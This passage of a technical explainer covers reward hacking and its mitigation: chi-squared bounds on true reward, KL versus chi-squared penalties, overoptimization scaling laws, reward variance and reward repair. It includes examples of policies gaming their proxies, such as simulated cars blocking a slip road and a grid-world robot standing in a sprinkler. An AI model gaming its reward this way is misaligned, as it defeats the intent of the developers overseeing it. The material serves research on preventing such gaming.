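Laidlaw and colleagues use the correlation to prove a lower limit on the change in true reward. It depends on how far the trained generator has moved from the base model, measured by the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\left(\frac{p_{\text{trained}}(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

$\chi^2$ is 0 if the trained generator makes each image as often as the base model does. If it keeps only half of the base model's output and makes those images twice as often, $\chi^2$ is 1. If it keeps only a quarter and makes those images four times as often, $\chi^2$ is 3.

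The proof takes four steps.

1. Standardise both rewards on the base model's images, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. Call the standardised proxy $\tilde Z$ and the standardised true reward $Z$.
2. Write the proxy as $\tilde Z = rZ + U$. The remainder $U$ is the part of the score that people do not share. It has mean 0, no correlation with $Z$, and variance $1 - r^2$.
3. Take averages over the trained generator's images. The proxy gain is then $r$ times the true gain, plus the average of $U$.
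4. Limit the average of $U$. Since $U$ averages 0 on the base model's images, its average after training is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[(p_{\text{trained}}/p_{\text{base}} - 1)\,U]$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of $\chi^2$ times the variance of $U$.

Rearranging gives

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

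with both gains in standard deviations on the base model's images. The result holds only if the trained generator makes no image that the base model could never make.

For a proxy gain of 1, the guarantee stays positive until $\chi^2$ reaches $1/(1-r^2)$. In Huang and colleagues' test of prompt following, the Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.62 for HPSv3 and 0.38 for CLIP-T. Using these correlations as $r$ gives $\chi^2$ limits of about 1.62 and 1.17, respectively. The same inequality shows that a proxy gain of 1 requires a $\chi^2$ of at least 1, so the guarantee is positive over only a very narrow range for the weaker proxy.

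Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter limit. For standardised rewards it is

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

where $g$ is the proxy gain. The table compares the two limits for $g = 1$.

| $\chi^2$ | $r = 0.62$, Laidlaw and colleagues | $r = 0.62$, tighter limit | $r = 0.38$, Laidlaw and colleagues | $r = 0.38$, tighter limit |
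|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.27 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.07 | −0.35 | −0.27 |
| 3.0 | −0.58 | −0.49 | −1.58 | −0.93 |

Both limits reach zero at the same $\chi^2$. They describe the worst case, in which training favours the images where the remainder $U$ does the most harm. A negative limit therefore means that the correlation no longer rules out harm, not that harm is likely.

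Best-of-$n$ selection shows how cautious the guarantee is. If no two images tie, selecting the best of $n$ gives $\chi^2 = (n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, whatever the scores. The table assumes normally distributed scores and uses Laidlaw and colleagues' limit. The last two columns give the expected true gain if scores and ratings are also jointly normal, in which case it equals $r$ times the proxy gain.

| $n$ | $\chi^2$ | Proxy gain | Worst case, $r = 0.62$ | Worst case, $r = 0.38$ | Joint normal, $r = 0.62$ | Joint normal, $r = 0.38$ |
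|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 1.03 | 0.23 | −0.05 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 3.27 | 1.42 | 0.01 | −0.65 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 7.26 | 1.77 | −0.56 | −1.91 | 1.09 | 0.67 |

With $r = 0.62$, the guarantee has almost run out at eight images, although under the normal assumption the selected images would keep improving. A developer can't tell from $r$ alone which column is closer to the truth.

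### Which correlation to use

The $r$ in the guarantee is Pearson's correlation, because the proof depends on how much variance the proxy and the true reward share. HPSv3's Spearman correlation in the same test was 0.76. Using that value by mistake would extend the guarantee for a proxy gain of 1 from a $\chi^2$ of 1.62 to 2.37.

The images also have to come from the base model. A correlation measured on many generators' images can be much higher, as it was in Hu and colleagues' study of subject-driven generation. The values 0.62 and 0.38 are therefore only illustrations and don't measure how safe HPSv3 and CLIP-T would be for a particular generator.

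The guarantee holds when the correlation is pooled over prompts, but it is often too weak to be useful. For the apples and chess games, choosing the highest-scored image for each prompt raises the proxy by only 0.06 standard deviations and gives a $\chi^2$ of 3. Even with $r = 0.91$, the guarantee allows a loss of about 0.7 standard deviations. Applying the formula to each prompt separately, using the correlation within that prompt, would show the lack of agreement directly.

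Rater noise has the opposite effect. If the true reward is the average over a large population, ratings from three people understate its correlation with the proxy. Under the earlier assumption that a single rating has a reliability of 0.5, correcting for noise would raise the correlation from 0.62 to about 0.72.

### Tests in traffic, medicine and language

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on their theory in five simulated settings, each with a proxy that goes wrong when a policy optimises it fully:

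- In traffic control, the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles and the true reward depends on commuting time. Trained cars blocked a motorway slip road, which let the traffic already on the motorway go faster.
- In a pandemic simulation, a policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- In glucose control, a policy gives insulin to simulated patients with diabetes. The proxy gives priority to the cost of treatment over the patient's health.
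- In the language-model setting, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the plants look watered.

In every setting, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy without a penalty lowered the true reward far below the base level. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands. For occupancy penalties, the table shows the better result of two versions, one based on situations alone and the other on situations and actions.

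| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −10.24 | −48.9 | same as on actions | 7.07 |
| Proxy, $\chi^2$ on occupancy | −1.15 | −10.68 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
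| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The largest improvements over the usual KL penalty come from comparing policies by their occupancy measures instead of their actions. In glucose control, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes almost the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose gradually moves far outside the healthy range. An image generator acts only once, so this advantage doesn't carry over.

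A policy can avoid reward hacking without doing well. In the pandemic setting, the best penalised policy was slightly better than the base policy but far worse than one trained on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, but a developer would not be able to observe the true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng instead train the policy against the worst true reward consistent with a given $r$. In the same settings, their method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and a competitive true reward. They chose $r$ by trying several values and comparing worst-case results, and the chosen values ranged from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 in glucose control. Because $r$ is usually known only approximately, it is unclear how far a developer can rely on any particular guarantee.

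### Chi-squared or KL

Flow-GRPO and similar methods use a KL penalty to keep the generator near the base model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this penalty as the most popular choice for language models as of 2026. The argument for using $\chi^2$ instead is that it more strongly penalises outputs that are rare under the base model. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio $p_{\text{trained}}/p_{\text{base}}$ over the trained generator's images, while $\chi^2$ averages the ratio itself, minus one. An image that has become 50 times as likely therefore contributes 3.9 to the KL average and 49 to the $\chi^2$ average.

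If 0.1% of the base model's images contain a flaw that the reward model scores very highly, and training raises that share to 5%, the KL divergence is about 0.15. Raising the share of images with warm lighting from 50% to 76.5% gives the same KL divergence. The $\chi^2$ divergence is 2.40 for the flaw and 0.28 for the lighting, so of the two penalties, only $\chi^2$ is larger for the rare exploit.

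Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely. They treat the proxy as the true reward plus a heavy-tailed error, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare. A policy can then raise its average proxy reward without limit by occasionally producing outputs with enormous errors, while its KL divergence from the base model stays close to zero and the true reward is no higher than before. If the proxy has finite variance on the base model's outputs, a small $\chi^2$ divergence rules this out, because the proxy gain can't exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations.

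Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error has a light tail and is independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound, a weak enough KL penalty allows the true reward to grow without limit. They tested two language reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores. A bounded reward, such as an object detector's score from 0 to 1, can't have a heavy tail. However, the errors of real reward models probably depend on the true reward. For instance, a bias towards glossy pictures could affect some subjects more than others.

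The experimental evidence for $\chi^2$ in one-step tasks is still limited. In the language-model setting, $\chi^2$ reached 16.94 and KL reached 16.81, a difference smaller than the KL result's standard deviation of 0.27 between runs. Using $\chi^2$ for images is also difficult in practice, because a diffusion model's probability for a finished image is hard to compute. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid a similar problem by training a second network to distinguish the outputs of the two policies and estimating the ratio from its predictions. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that this network needed considerably more training than it originally received.

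Either penalty can also prevent useful changes. *iADD* (2026) tested a KL penalty on image diffusion models. The penalty reduced exploitation of the reward, but the paper's main test method, which had no such penalty, balanced reward and diversity better.

### How the true reward rises and falls

The theory puts a bound on the possible damage, but it doesn't predict when the true reward will start to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured that point for language models from the GPT-3 series. Collecting human judgements throughout training would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the larger model.

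As they optimised each proxy, the true reward, as defined by the large model, rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its initial level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the true reward returns to its initial level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Over-optimisation begins at the peak, while reward hacking, as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, begins only when the true reward falls below its initial level.

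Larger reward models and more training data generally gave a higher peak, although data made little difference below about 2,000 comparisons. The KL penalty acted much like stopping early. It didn't improve the true reward available at a given distance from the initial policy, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so the same KL limit would not be equally safe for both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

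The observed fall requires errors that are larger among high-scoring outputs or that depend on the true reward. Random error alone would not explain it. If the proxy equals a normally distributed true reward plus independent normal noise, the expected true reward still rises with the proxy score, but more slowly.

### Why accuracy alone does not predict training

A reward model can agree perfectly with people and still be slow to train on. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, which is how much a reward model's scores vary across a policy's own outputs for one prompt. If all likely outputs have nearly the same score, changing their probabilities hardly changes the average reward, and each update is tiny. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure this, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

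Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power $-1/3$. If the variance were 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time would be ten times as long. The limit applies to both the true reward and the proxy.

They tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using a strong existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of Pythia's own outputs and answers from a public dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate proxy by shrinking the gaps between true rewards without changing their order. The table shows four of the seven rewards, all on a common scale.

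| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's outputs | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on Pythia's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate proxy raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, one proxy worked better than the true reward. Across the six proxies, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's outputs. Averaging reward variance with accuracy, measured on both kinds of output, gave a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlation is not a general rule, because there were only six proxies and one was designed to be accurate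 but slow.

A reward model's accuracy matters more as training continues. With an imperfect proxy, the true reward levelled off earlier and sometimes fell. Reward models that were accurate on the public dataset but not on Pythia's own outputs tended to cause reward hacking, which is a practical reason to test a reward model on outputs from the generator it will train. A reward model can also work well for one generator but not another, because it may separate one generator's outputs well and give the other's nearly equal scores.

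GRPO reduces the problem of low reward variance by rescaling the scores within each group. Razin and colleagues prove their theorems for the plain expected reward, but they report that their conclusions also hold for GRPO in practice. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so reward variance does not affect it, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

### Repairing a proxy with feedback

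Developers can also correct the proxy once training has exposed its mistakes. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the original proxy and add a learned correction $g$:

$$\hat r = r_{\text{proxy}} + g$$

Preference-Based Reward Repair repeats three steps. It trains a policy on the current reward, collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, and fits $g$ to all the preferences so far. The comparisons therefore concentrate on whatever the trained policy has learned to exploit.

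Many corrections could fit the same preference. If people reject a run in which cars block the slip road, $g$ could lower that run's reward or raise the reward of the run they preferred. The training loss favours the first option and discourages any correction where the original proxy already agrees with the preference. The vetoes in the Arena experiment similarly cancelled undeserved preference scores without rewarding anything new, but they relied on handwritten checks instead of comparisons.

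Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and grid-world settings. After two corrections, it matched the best alternative in traffic and achieved a clearly higher true reward than every alternative in the other three settings. The alternatives included learning a reward from preferences alone and keeping the faulty proxy but adding a penalty like the one Laidlaw and colleagues propose. The repaired policies outperformed the reference policy in all four settings.

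They prove that once the trained policy stops changing, its true reward is at least as high as the reference policy's. The repaired reward is then no longer hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. It is also unhackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, but only for the set containing those two policies. The proof assumes consistent, noise-free preferences, and in the experiments a computer generated the preferences from the known true reward. Real raters would be less consistent and could miss the same details that the proxy omits. In glucose control, training on the repaired reward for much longer made the policy worse again.
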